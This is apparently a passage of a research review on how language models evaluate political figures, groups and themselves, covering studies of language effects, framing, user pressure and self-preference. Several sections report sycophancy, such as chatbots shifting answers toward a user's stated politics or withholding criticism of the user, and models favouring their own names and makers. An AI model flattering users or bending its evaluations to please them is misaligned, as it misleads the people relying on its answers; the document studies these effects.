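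To show the combined effect, Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese, and listed the 20 people with the largest differences in each direction. The 20 whom the American models portrayed more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The 20 whom the Chinese models portrayed more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

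These lists rest on at most six American and four Chinese ratings per person, so a large difference for one person is weak evidence. Ten ratings can be divided into a group of six and a group of four in 210 ways, and if all ten are different, two of those ways put every rating in one group above every rating in the other. Even if American and Chinese ratings didn't really differ, chance would then separate them completely for about 38 of the nearly 4,000 people. But chance wouldn't fill one list with Chinese dissidents and the other with communist leaders, so the overall pattern is real.

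Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. These are comparisons among models, so they don't show that Grok is conservative by the standards of American voters. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter given how many people use these models.

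### What the ratings measure

The preprint called the ratings "moral assessments", while the journal version describes them as measuring how positively a model portrays each person. The newer description is more accurate, because a portrayal can be negative without its author making a moral judgement.

The rating also depends on how the model reads its own text. Take the sentence "He was imprisoned for inciting subversion." One model may read it as an account of a crime and another as a sympathetic account of persecution. Let t be the warmth of a model's description and g its tendency to rate descriptions generously. If s(1,2) is the rating that model 2 gives to model 1's text, then

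s(1,2) = t(1) + g(2)

Buyl and colleagues had each model rate only its own text, so the difference between two models is

s(1,1) − s(2,2) = [t(1) − t(2)] + [g(1) − g(2)]

Suppose two models describe a dissident equally warmly, but model 1 rates any such text 0.75 and model 2 rates it 0.50. Model 1 then appears to favour the dissident by 0.25, although the descriptions don't differ at all. If each model also rated the other's text, researchers could remove the difference in generosity:

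t(1) − t(2) = [s(1,1) + s(1,2) − s(2,1) − s(2,2)] / 2

In the example, this gives (0.75 + 0.50 − 0.75 − 0.50)/2 = 0. If how generously a model rates a text depends on who wrote it, perhaps because the model favours its own style, the researchers would need other models as judges. They could fairly argue that a model's reading of a text about a dissident is also evidence of its attitude, but it is still useful to know whether a low rating came from how the text was written or how the model judged it.

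Even with a perfect judge, a negative portrayal might reflect only the facts that the model selected. As De Bie says, a model always has to choose what to emphasise. That choice could come from an evaluation of the person, or the model could be reproducing the emphasis of the articles it learned from. To test whether the name affects the choice, researchers could have a model summarise ten facts, five flattering and five damning, in three sentences, then repeat the task with the same facts under a different name. If the model picks damning facts for one name and flattering ones for the other, the articles' emphasis alone can't explain the difference, though the names' reputations still might.

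The study provides little evidence about whether a model would rate the same person the same way twice. It collected 307,307 answers, which is 3,991 people times 77 combinations of model and language, so each model described each person only once per language. Averages over hundreds of people are still informative, but Claude's "neutral" for Snowden comes from one description, rated once, and a second attempt might have produced "positive".

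Comparing one person's ratings across languages is also risky. Ratings were higher on average in Arabic and Chinese than in the other languages, and subtracting each language's average wouldn't fix this. Every model rated Nicholas Winton, who helped rescue hundreds of Jewish children from the Nazis, "very positive" in every language. Subtracting the averages would make the models appear to disagree about him.

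### Estimating what the public thinks

Researchers can explicitly ask a model to report other people's opinions. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, analysed part of the data that Cen and colleagues had collected during the 2024 American election. The models were prompted to predict what percentage of voters would report a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On 23 September, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42 per cent favourable and 51 per cent unfavourable for Harris.

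Most models were much less accurate than that. Polls showed opinion of Harris almost evenly divided, but each of the nine model set-ups with usable answers overestimated her popularity on average. The median prediction was about 60 per cent favourable, and GPT-4o's was well above 80. Errors about Trump were typically 5 to 10 points, and their direction varied by poll. Web search didn't reliably help.

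Parikh and colleagues note that they measured the models' beliefs about public opinion, not the models' own preferences. The models may have overestimated support for Harris because their training data overrepresented her supporters, or because she had only recently become a presidential candidate and there was less data about her. A favourable evaluation of Harris might also have influenced the estimates, but we can't tell from the predictions alone. GPT-4o's prediction for Trump never changed during the study, but a prediction can be stable without expressing an attitude towards him.

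Models can make similar estimates about groups. In *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024) asked five older models questions such as "Do Korean people like Japanese people?" and compared the answers with polls. For nationalities, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. GPT-4 had the highest, but its correlation for religions was only 0.15. Tanaka and colleagues scored each answer with software that measures the emotional tone of its words. That was reasonable for their purpose, but researchers looking for a model's own evaluations can't rely on tone alone, because the software would score "many people dislike Koreans" as negative toward Koreans even if the model were only reporting a poll.

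Surveys often measure attitudes with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a person or group from 0 (unfavourable) to 100 (favourable). Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, were among the first to use these questions to study language models. They took Americans' ratings of 16 people and 14 groups, including Joe Biden, feminists and big business, from a 2020 survey. They trained one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats.

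Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and software scored the tone of the results; neither copy gave a rating from 0 to 100. In 97 per cent of cases, the copy that was warmer towards a target matched the party whose members had rated that target higher. Scoring the tweets that mentioned a person's surname or a group's name was 93 per cent accurate, so much of this information was available directly from the tweets. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic copy's most likely next word was "hero" and the Republican copy's was "liar".

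Jiang and colleagues treat these outputs as the views of the two communities. But the Republican copy tends to disparage Anthony Fauci, so in the functional sense it arguably has an attitude towards him. When nearly all the training text takes one side, a model's evaluation of someone and the reputation it has learned for them may be the same. The two are easier to tell apart in a chatbot that can call someone popular while speaking badly of them.

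### Asking newer models for approval

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, did ask models directly for evaluations. They tested eight models, most of them newer than those in Buyl and colleagues' study, on the leaders of 197 countries in English and Mandarin. The 39 questions came from opinion surveys, and the four-point answer scale had no middle option. The average answers, rescaled to run from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable), were generally close to zero:

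| Model | English: authoritarian leaders | English: democratic leaders | Mandarin: authoritarian leaders | Mandarin: democratic leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

All eight models favoured democratic leaders in both languages, but the gap was smaller in Mandarin for six of them. This fits Buyl and colleagues' finding that language affects how models portray political figures, although it isn't a repeat of their experiment.

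Only some of the 39 questions ask for an evaluation. "Do you approve or disapprove of how X is handling the economy?" does, but one item asks whether thinking about the leader "typically" evokes fear, which is closer to a question about the leader's reputation. Another asks whether the leader can get things done, and someone could say yes about an efficient tyrant. Separate averages for approval, abilities and emotional reactions would therefore be more informative than a single average of all the items.

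Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did separate fame from approval in another test. When they asked models to name role models of various nationalities, over a third of the politicians named in English were authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. A model might take "role model" to mean "important person", so they reworded the question for 20 countries. These are the percentages of named politicians whom an AI judge classed as authoritarian:

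| Model and language | "Role model" | "Role model", defined as someone admirable | "Famous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, English | 33 | 19 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, English | 33 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-4o, Mandarin | 43 | 31 | 55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Mandarin | 64 | 67 | 78 |

Asking for famous people raised the percentage in every case, so the models weren't treating "role model" as a synonym for "celebrity". The definition lowered it in five of the six combinations of model and language tested. In English, DeepSeek V3's percentage fell from 33 to 19, which suggests that it had named some figures only because they were well known. The remaining authoritarian names could reflect approval, or they could reflect local reputations, since many of these countries have had few prominent democratic politicians. Three other AI judges largely agreed with the original judge's classifications, a check that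 Buyl and colleagues' ratings lack.

A model may also respond to a politician's message without evaluating the politician. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models on politicians' social media posts and cautions that the results don't show that the models generally support or oppose any political group.

### Tests that separate reputation from evaluation

A simple approach is to ask about many politicians twice, once for the model's own rating and once for its estimate of the public's rating. If a is the model's rating and r is its estimate, researchers can fit the line

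a = c + dr + u

Here c and d are constants, and u is the part of the model's rating that its estimate of public opinion doesn't explain. Suppose the model estimates that politicians P and Q are each liked by 45 per cent of the public, but it consistently rates P at 4.1 out of 5 and Q at 2.6. Their overall popularity can't explain the gap, but their reputations in a narrower group might, for example if journalists wrote most of the training data about them. Researchers should therefore also ask the model to estimate what journalists, party members and other groups think of them.

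A small u wouldn't prove that the model is only repeating a reputation, because its own evaluation may agree with the public's. To separate the two, researchers can invent people and vary their records and reputations independently. For example, a model might give these ratings out of 5 to four invented mayors:

| | Widely admired | Widely disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Honest record | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Took bribes | 1.9 | 1.5 |

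Taking bribes lowers the model's evaluation of a mayor by 2.6 points, while being disliked lowers it by only 0.4. This model evaluates mayors mainly by what they did. If the figures were reversed, its evaluations would mainly reflect public opinion.

Researchers have run some of these tests, or parts of them:

| Test | What it separates | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the model's own rating and for its estimate of the public's | Evaluation and perceived popularity | Partly: Cen and colleagues asked about both the candidates' traits and their popularity, but Parikh and colleagues analysed only the popularity estimates |
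| Ask for role models and for famous people | Approval and fame | Yes, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |
| Show the same record with and without the name | The effect of the record and the effect of the name | In hiring, where famous names have raised applicants' ratings, but not in these studies of political figures |
| Give an invented person the same record as a real one | A view of the conduct and a view of the particular person | Not in these studies |
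| Vary the record and reputation of invented people | Response to facts and response to other people's opinions | Not in these studies |

Hiding a name works poorly for very famous people. A model will probably recognise Snowden from a description of a contractor who leaked American surveillance secrets and fled to Russia. It is less likely to connect him with an invented contractor who leaked comparable secrets from another country. If the model rates the two men the same, its view of Snowden probably follows from a general view of such leaks. That can still be an attitude towards Snowden, as in the expectancy-value model, where an attitude is built from beliefs about a person's attributes. If the model rates Snowden much lower, something specific to him affects the rating, possibly his reputation.

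To test whether a model is repeating Snowden's reputation or giving its own evaluation, researchers could tell it that most people have come to admire him, without adding any new facts about what he did. If the model is repeating his reputation, its rating of him should rise. If it has its own evaluation, the rating should stay roughly the same, unless the model changes its ratings whenever it is told that other people disagree.

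## Resistance to framing, argument and user pressure

A model's evaluation of a person or group should change only for a good reason. News that a court had ruled Edward Snowden's leaks lawful might be a good reason, but news that most people admire him shouldn't change the model's own evaluation of him.

Take a model that rates a senator 2 out of 5 because a court convicted her of fraud. Three kinds of message might raise that rating:

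- Framing presents the same facts in a different light ("the senator, who is rebuilding her career after a conviction").
- Evidence, or an argument that bears on the matter, gives a reason to think differently ("an appeal court has overturned her conviction").
- Pressure hints at the answer the user would like ("I've voted for her all my life, and I hope you like her too").

### When an evaluation should change

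Researchers can use the expectancy-value model to calculate how far the senator's rating should move. Suppose the language model puts the probability that she committed fraud at 0.9, and committing fraud lowers anyone's rating by 2 points. If news of the appeal reduces the probability to 0.2, her rating should rise by (0.9 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.4 points. Framing and pressure give no reason to change the probability or the 2-point penalty, so neither should move the rating. Researchers can ask the language model for the probability before and after the news and check whether the rating moves by the predicted amount, without having to decide for themselves how persuasive the news should be.

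A model that rated the senator 2 out of 5 regardless of the prompt would pass any test of resistance, but so would a program that prints "2 out of 5" in reply to everything. If the rating doesn't change when the model is told about the appeal, either the conviction was never the reason for the rating or the model isn't using what it reads.

People who think carefully about a message also tend to resist weak arguments more than strong ones. In 1981 Richard Petty and colleagues told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. Students who expected to take it themselves were persuaded by strong arguments for the exam but not by weak ones, almost regardless of who had supposedly written them. For students who thought the exam was ten years away, the author's expertise mattered more than the quality of the arguments.

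Resistance can also come from practice. William McGuire found that people easily lose beliefs they have never had to defend, and that reading a few weak objections with answers helped them keep those beliefs when they later faced stronger objections. This made the beliefs harder to change but no truer. A developer could presumably train a model in much the same way to keep its attitude toward a politician under pressure.

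One successful attempt at persuasion does not prove that an attitude is weak. According to *Attitude Strength*, some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes, though researchers used to assume that virtually all of them work better on weak ones. A test therefore needs several kinds of message.

Framing, argument and user pressure can overlap. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was recently full, so a choice of words can carry information. A user who says "I worked for her for ten years and never saw her lie" is both applying pressure and giving evidence. Experiments are easiest to interpret when each message clearly belongs to one kind.

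### The paraphrase baseline

A model may change its answer after any rewording, so the number of answers that a framing flips exaggerates its effect. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, dealt with this by also counting how many answers a neutral paraphrase flips. The excess is

excess = (share flipped by the framing) − (share flipped by paraphrase)

The researchers assembled 24,070 dilemmas with two options each, including moral dilemmas, choices about which patient to treat first, and US Supreme Court cases. They took the majority of ten answers as the model's decision, then reframed the dilemma in favour of the option it had rejected. One framing retold the story to emphasise a value, such as security. Another stressed the short-term effects of the rejected option and the long-term effects of the chosen one. The third described the rejected option more vividly, as though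 it were happening at that moment. They also paraphrased the dilemmas by translating the text into another language and back.

The percentages of decisions that flipped in the three main models were:

| Model | Value-laden story (paraphrase) | Time emphasis (paraphrase) | Vividness (paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9 (18.0) | 30.2 (23.3) | 17.4 (18.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3 (21.4) | 23.0 (15.9) | 8.6 (11.3) |
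| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 (21.5) | 37.9 (19.8) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Across six model families, value-laden stories flipped an average of 21.3 more decisions per hundred than paraphrasing did. Time emphasis flipped 8.6 more, and vividness flipped about the same number as paraphrasing. Vividness flipped 17.4 per cent of Llama's decisions, which would have looked like a framing effect without the paraphrasing baseline, but paraphrasing flipped slightly more.

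The 0.213 may partly reflect responses to new information. In one of the paper's examples, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster, and the value-laden version calls the sacrifice the "singular, guaranteed path" to survival. This adds that there is no other way, which is relevant to the decision. An AI judge scored the value-laden stories 4.4 out of 5 on average for preserving the facts, compared with 4.9 for the other framings.

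Hwang and colleagues also tried instructing the models to evaluate the options objectively. Flip rates rose to between 51 and 53 per cent, but this doesn't show that the instruction made framing more powerful. Random choices between two options would also flip half the time, and Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts often shift the model's original choices too.

The baseline applies directly to evaluations of people and groups, but the percentages may differ. They come from small models deciding about unfamiliar dilemmas, and a model trained on a lot of text about a senator might be harder to sway.

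### Words that take sides

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied framing that users apply without meaning to. They asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, swapping the terms that opposing sides use. One version of a question about British military aid referred to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The models either rated their agreement on a five-point scale or wrote answers of up to 50 words, which three AI judges rated on the same scale.

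On the six topics covered in all three countries, the average gap between the two versions was:

| Answer format | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Open text | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The gap varied much more between topics than between countries. Across both formats, it was 1.10 points for Gaza and 0.28 for immigration. Swapping the terms moved 24.0 per cent of multiple-choice answers to the other side of the issue in the seven open-weight models and 7.3 per cent in the three proprietary models.

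Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked each question five times, which separates the effect of wording from chance. These are some of the multiple-choice results:

| Model | Gap between the two wordings | Average range across five runs of one wording | Prompts on which runs took opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.004 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 1.104 | 8.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.591 | 4.3% |
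| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 1.709 | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.037 | 0% |

Command A gave almost exactly the same answer every time it saw the same wording, but its answers to the two wordings differed by more than a point. Someone who tested only repeatability would have concluded that it had a settled view, but which view would have depended on the wording they used. Qwen was less sensitive to the wording, but its answers varied so much from run to run that one answer would have told a user little about its average. Only Gemini was steady across both wordings and repeated runs.

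The study did not measure how often neutral rewording changes answers, but the direction of the changes partly makes up for this. Such rewording should shift answers in both directions about equally often. In open text, 7.2 per cent of the pairs switched sides in the direction expected from the terms, and 0.3 per cent in the opposite direction.

The answer format matters because a rating has to express everything in one number. A model that supports aid to Ukraine but objects to the phrase "Kiev regime" might lower its rating, whereas in open text it can support the aid and avoid the phrase. It can also set out both sides, which a judge will probably score near the middle. Nine of the ten models had a larger gap in multiple choice than in open text, but the formats differ in other ways too, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues don't claim that the format caused the difference. The judges also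 add some uncertainty, since 9.8 per cent of the open-weight models' open-text pairs switched sides by the median of the three judges, but 20.5 per cent did by the most sensitive judge alone.

Another part of the study shows how easily the format can produce an apparent framing effect. The models rated separate statements from each side, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages. The seven open-weight models averaged 4.29 for statements from one side and 2.47 for statements from the other. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reversed the second score and got a gap of 4.29 − (6 − 2.47) = 0.76. The earlier formula for response bias gives b = (4.29 + 2.47)/2 − 3 = 0.38, exactly half that gap. A general tendency to agree would therefore look just like a framing effect, and the researchers accept that this comparison doesn't establish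 a change of policy view. The swapped terms don't have this problem, because in both versions the models rate their agreement with the same policy.

The researchers also acknowledge that opposing terms aren't strictly equivalent. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war started, and "Kiev regime" suggests something about the user's politics. The gap could therefore combine the effects of framing, a disputed claim and a hint of the user's views.

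### Views that follow the user

Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want to hear. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested for it by keeping the survey question the same and adding a short description of the user. Describing the user as liberal rather than conservative moved the average answer by between 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. The description contained no arguments or facts about the policy, so this test isolates the effect of user pressure better than swapping terms does.

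A user's politics and a user's stated opinion are different kinds of pressure. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a political label alone shifted the answers of all 13 models tested. The models most affected by a label tended to be the least affected by an opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, shifted by 4.6 points for a label and 10.3 for an opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion, leaning left when the user leaned right. Its answer still depended on the user, though not in a sycophantic way.

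These tests used single questions. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model hold whole conversations with ChatGPT-4o and xAI's Grok. The DeepSeek model played five kinds of American, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in three tones. It argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccines without naming its ideology, and stopped when it judged either that it had persuaded the chatbot or that it never would. The researchers ran each combination 100 times.

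In *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-4o check the transcripts to see whether the simulated user had changed its position instead. In most conditions, the simulated user kept its position in over 85 per cent of conversations.

The 60 to 90 per cent figure still overstates the case for sycophancy, because the simulated users made arguments, some of them good, as well as revealing their politics. For example, a chatbot that comes to agree with a liberal user that the 2020 election was secure may be right rather than sycophantic.

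The questions at the end of each conversation are better evidence, because every simulated user asked the same ones. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to more than 85 per cent of liberal and centrist users, but only about 60 to 70 per cent of right-wing populists. The other answers usually softened the "no" by mentioning "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said "no" to almost everyone. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the election question leaves more room for hedging. They also regard their results as an upper limit, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do.

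Two users with opposite politics could each think the same chatbot firmly shares their view, because each could ask repeatedly, in different words, and get a consistent answer. The chatbot's stable tendency in that case would be to agree with the user, which would be little evidence of how it evaluates the person or group they asked about.

Sarah Cen, who worked on the study of the 2024 election, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the exchange with the user shape what follows. The generic start would help, but the exchange might not, since Bisbee and colleagues found that the wording of the chatbots' replies grew modestly closer to the user's as conversations went on.

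### Evaluations of people and groups

Few experiments have tested how framing, argument or pressure affects a model's evaluations of people or groups, and none of the studies described so far gives a model both a good and a bad argument about the same named person.

The closest test of pressure involves anonymous strangers. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They showed each post to seven models, both as a story about somebody else and as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it, and pushes the jury towards a conviction. The model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger, but when the juror was the user, it said that the experience must have been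 surprising and potentially intense, and that jurors are expected to remain impartial.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7 per cent of its critical judgements when the person was the user, and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46.3 per cent. The opposite change was much rarer in every model. Mentioning that the user had been feeling a particular emotion, such as loneliness, made most models withhold more, with an increase of 17 to 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

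Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because Li and colleagues asked the models to comment on the stranger's actions but gave no instruction with the user's own post. A friend who isn't asked for a verdict may keep quiet without having changed their mind. Adding "Was I wrong?" to the user's version would show how much criticism the models still withhold when asked. The experiment also can't show whether an existing attitude resists pressure, because the models had no earlier information about these people.

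*Poli-Bias* (2026) similarly compares a model's analysis of a war when the user comes from the aggressor country with its analysis when the user comes from the country under attack. A pair of answers scores +1 if the analysis shifts towards the user's country, −1 if it shifts away, and 0 otherwise. The average over 256 pairs is the model's sycophancy index. An index of zero could mean that the user's nationality never mattered or that it shifted the analysis in both directions equally often, so the share of pairs that changed is as important as the average.

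The audit of ChatGPT and Grok also asked for book recommendations, and the answers named specific authors. Grok made 98 per cent of its recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein to the progressive user, and it recommended Ann Coulter's books almost entirely to conservatives. A good bookseller might do the same without changing their opinion of either author. Asking Grok to rate Klein's honesty after each conversation would better test whether its opinion of her changes.

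### A full test for one target

A researcher could test the model's evaluation of the senator by sending it one of several messages, then asking the same neutral question about her. Each message needs its own set of fresh conversations, so that the effects don't add up. These invented ratings, out of 5, show what three kinds of model might do:

| What comes before the neutral question | Responds only to evidence | Never changes | Follows the user |
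|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Nothing, with the question paraphrased | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hostile framing: "the disgraced senator" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Friendly framing: "rebuilding her career" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Pressure: "I hope you like her too" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Bad argument: "she comes from a respected family" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Good argument: the appeal court's ruling | 3.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
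| The ruling, several unrelated questions, then the neutral question | 3.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| The ruling in an earlier conversation, then a new one | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model that responds to evidence and the one that follows the user both rise to 3.4 after the good argument, so it takes the bad argument to tell them apart. Subtracting the change after the bad argument from the change after the good one gives 1.4 for the model that responds to evidence, and zero for both the model that follows the user and the one that never changes. Researchers need to report both changes because the difference alone can't distinguish those last two models.

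Real ratings would also vary by chance and with wording. The variation across paraphrases shows how much of the change after a framing could come from these sources alone. The arguments need a baseline too, such as an irrelevant remark of the same length, because any extra text might shift the rating a little.

Researchers should also test messages both for and against the person or group. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that wording from one side moved answers 0.74 points from those given to the original survey questions, while wording from the other side moved them 0.23. If the senator's rating rises after good news, researchers should check that it falls after equally well-supported bad news, such as a second conviction.

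Evidence used to test whether a model will revise its attitude has to be believable. A model that knows a real senator's conviction still stands would be right to doubt a made-up ruling overturning it. Researchers could use a real event from after the model's training and include the court's judgment in the message. An invented senator would avoid the problem, but the model would have no existing attitude to test.

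When the researcher repeats the neutral question in the same conversation, the earlier message is still in the model's input, so it isn't surprising if the change lasts. The researcher can learn more by having the user withdraw the message. If the user explains that the ruling concerned another senator with the same name, a model that responds to evidence should return to 2.0. If the user says, "Actually, I can't stand her", that model's rating should stay at 3.4, while the rating from a model that follows the user should drop.

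In a new conversation, all three models should return to 2.0, because the ruling is no longer in the input. A different rating would suggest that something had carried over. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied two ways this could happen in ChatGPT, through its memory feature and through users' saved custom instructions. Researchers should turn both off to ask the neutral question without carryover, then repeat the test with both on, since many people use ChatGPT that way. If ChatGPT had saved a note that the user admires the senator, a version that follows the user might keep rating her 3.4 in that user's new conversations while everyone else got 2.0.

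## Whether the attitude belongs to the model or to a persona

In that example, ChatGPT would rate the senator 3.4 because of a saved note. Deleting the note would return the rating to 2.0 without changing the model, so the extra 1.4 points belong to the product, not the model. When a chatbot speaks well or badly of someone, the evaluation may come from what the network learned in training, from the character it is speaking as, or from text that a company has added to its input.

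### Where an attitude could reside

A language model can write lines for almost any character, so *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator (the network and the software that samples from it) from the characters it produces. It argues that the simulator has no beliefs or preferences of its own, although a character can appear to have them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a model learns from internet text to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. They think it is sensible to discuss the Assistant's values, as one would a fictional character's, but riskier to attribute values to the network.

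They leave open whether there is anything behind the character. The network may be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, or like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. Nobody has to settle this to find out where an attitude comes from. Researchers can change one thing at a time and see when the evaluation disappears:

| Possible holder of the attitude | What researchers should find |
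|---|---|
| The weights | The evaluation recurs in every role, with or without a system prompt |
| The default assistant | It appears when the model speaks as itself and disappears when the model plays somebody else |
| An assigned role | It appears with the role, and other models show it when they play the same role |
| The whole product | It appears in the company's app and disappears when researchers send questions to the same weights without the app's instructions, search results or saved notes |

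*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) proposes another candidate, a character that exists within the conversation even if several models take turns producing it. To test this, researchers could switch models halfway through a conversation in which the character has been disparaging the senator. If the new model keeps disparaging her but doesn't do so in a fresh conversation, the dislike came from the transcript.

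### Good words, bad words and a missing name

The most thorough experiments on this question tested chatbots' attitudes towards themselves, their makers and their makers' chief executives. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In most of them, the model saw eight good words, such as "love" and "success", mixed with eight bad ones, such as "war" and "dumb", and had to write one of two names after each word. If GPT-4o wrote "GPT" after seven of the good words and "Gemini" after six of the bad ones, 13 of its 16 choices favoured GPT, for a score of 0.81, compared with 0.5 by chance.

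They began with the companies' public websites, running each comparison 80 times. GPT-4o scored 0.984 against Gemini and 0.901 against Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 also strongly favoured themselves, with scores from 0.867 to 0.970. These figures leave out some runs in which Claude wrote its own name after every word, including the bad ones, usually explaining that it didn't want to insult a competitor. Counting those runs lowers Claude's score against Gemini from 0.934 to 0.862.

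Lehr and colleagues then repeated the GPT-4o experiments through OpenAI's API, which lets developers send text directly to a model. The preference disappeared, and GPT-4o's score against Claude was 0.513 over 240 runs.

GPT-4o was rarely even-handed within a run, even though this average looks like indifference. It favoured GPT in 120 runs and Claude in 118, with two ties. The standard deviation was 0.462, close to the maximum of 0.5 that it would reach if every run were entirely one-sided. The favourite in each run may have been random. A habit of giving the good words to the first name would also look like neutrality, as Claude Opus 4.8's "B" answers did, because each name came first in half the runs. Lehr and colleagues published their transcripts, so anyone could check for this habit by separating the runs by name order.

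The website and the API differ in their system prompts. ChatGPT's apparently opens with "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", and the API adds no such line. Without it, GPT-4o was unsure what it was, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered Claude 2.0. Lehr and colleagues therefore added one sentence giving the model either its real name or a rival's:

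| Model and comparison | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: Llama over Qwen | 0.643 | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek V3.2: DeepSeek over Mistral | 0.958 | 0.606 |

The preference for GPT came back when GPT-4o was told its name, and reversed almost completely when it was told that it was Gemini. GPT-4o also favoured Kingo when told that it was Kingo, a chatbot made by Ramp AI, scoring 0.001 for GPT over Kingo. Lehr and colleagues had invented both the chatbot and the company, so GPT-4o can't have learned a preference for Kingo in training. The weights seem to contain a tendency to favour whatever the model takes itself to be, and the system prompt supplies the name.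 DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it still leaned towards its real name when told that it was Mistral.

Because the choices are forced, a model that used its own name only to break ties could still score 0.943. The 16 choices in a run also aren't independent, since a model that has just written "GPT" after "love" and "joy" has an obvious pattern to continue.

### Altman, Pichai and Amodei

The same method gave quite different results when Lehr and colleagues replaced the chatbots' names with those of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. GPT-4o's score for Altman over Pichai was 0.380 when it was told that it was ChatGPT and 0.090 when it was told that it was Gemini. It favoured Pichai under both identities, but more strongly as Gemini.

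This suggests a base evaluation of the two men plus a shift towards whichever side the model is on. If the shift is equally large in both directions, then

score when told its real name = base + shift

score when told it is the rival = base − shift

The base is therefore the average of the two scores, and the shift is half the difference between them:

| Model and comparison | Real name | Rival's name | Base | Shift |
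|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 | 0.473 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 0.979 | 0.100 | 0.540 | 0.440 |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 0.380 | 0.090 | 0.235 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 0.802 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 0.852 | 0.440 | 0.646 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 0.963 | 0.949 | 0.956 | 0.007 |
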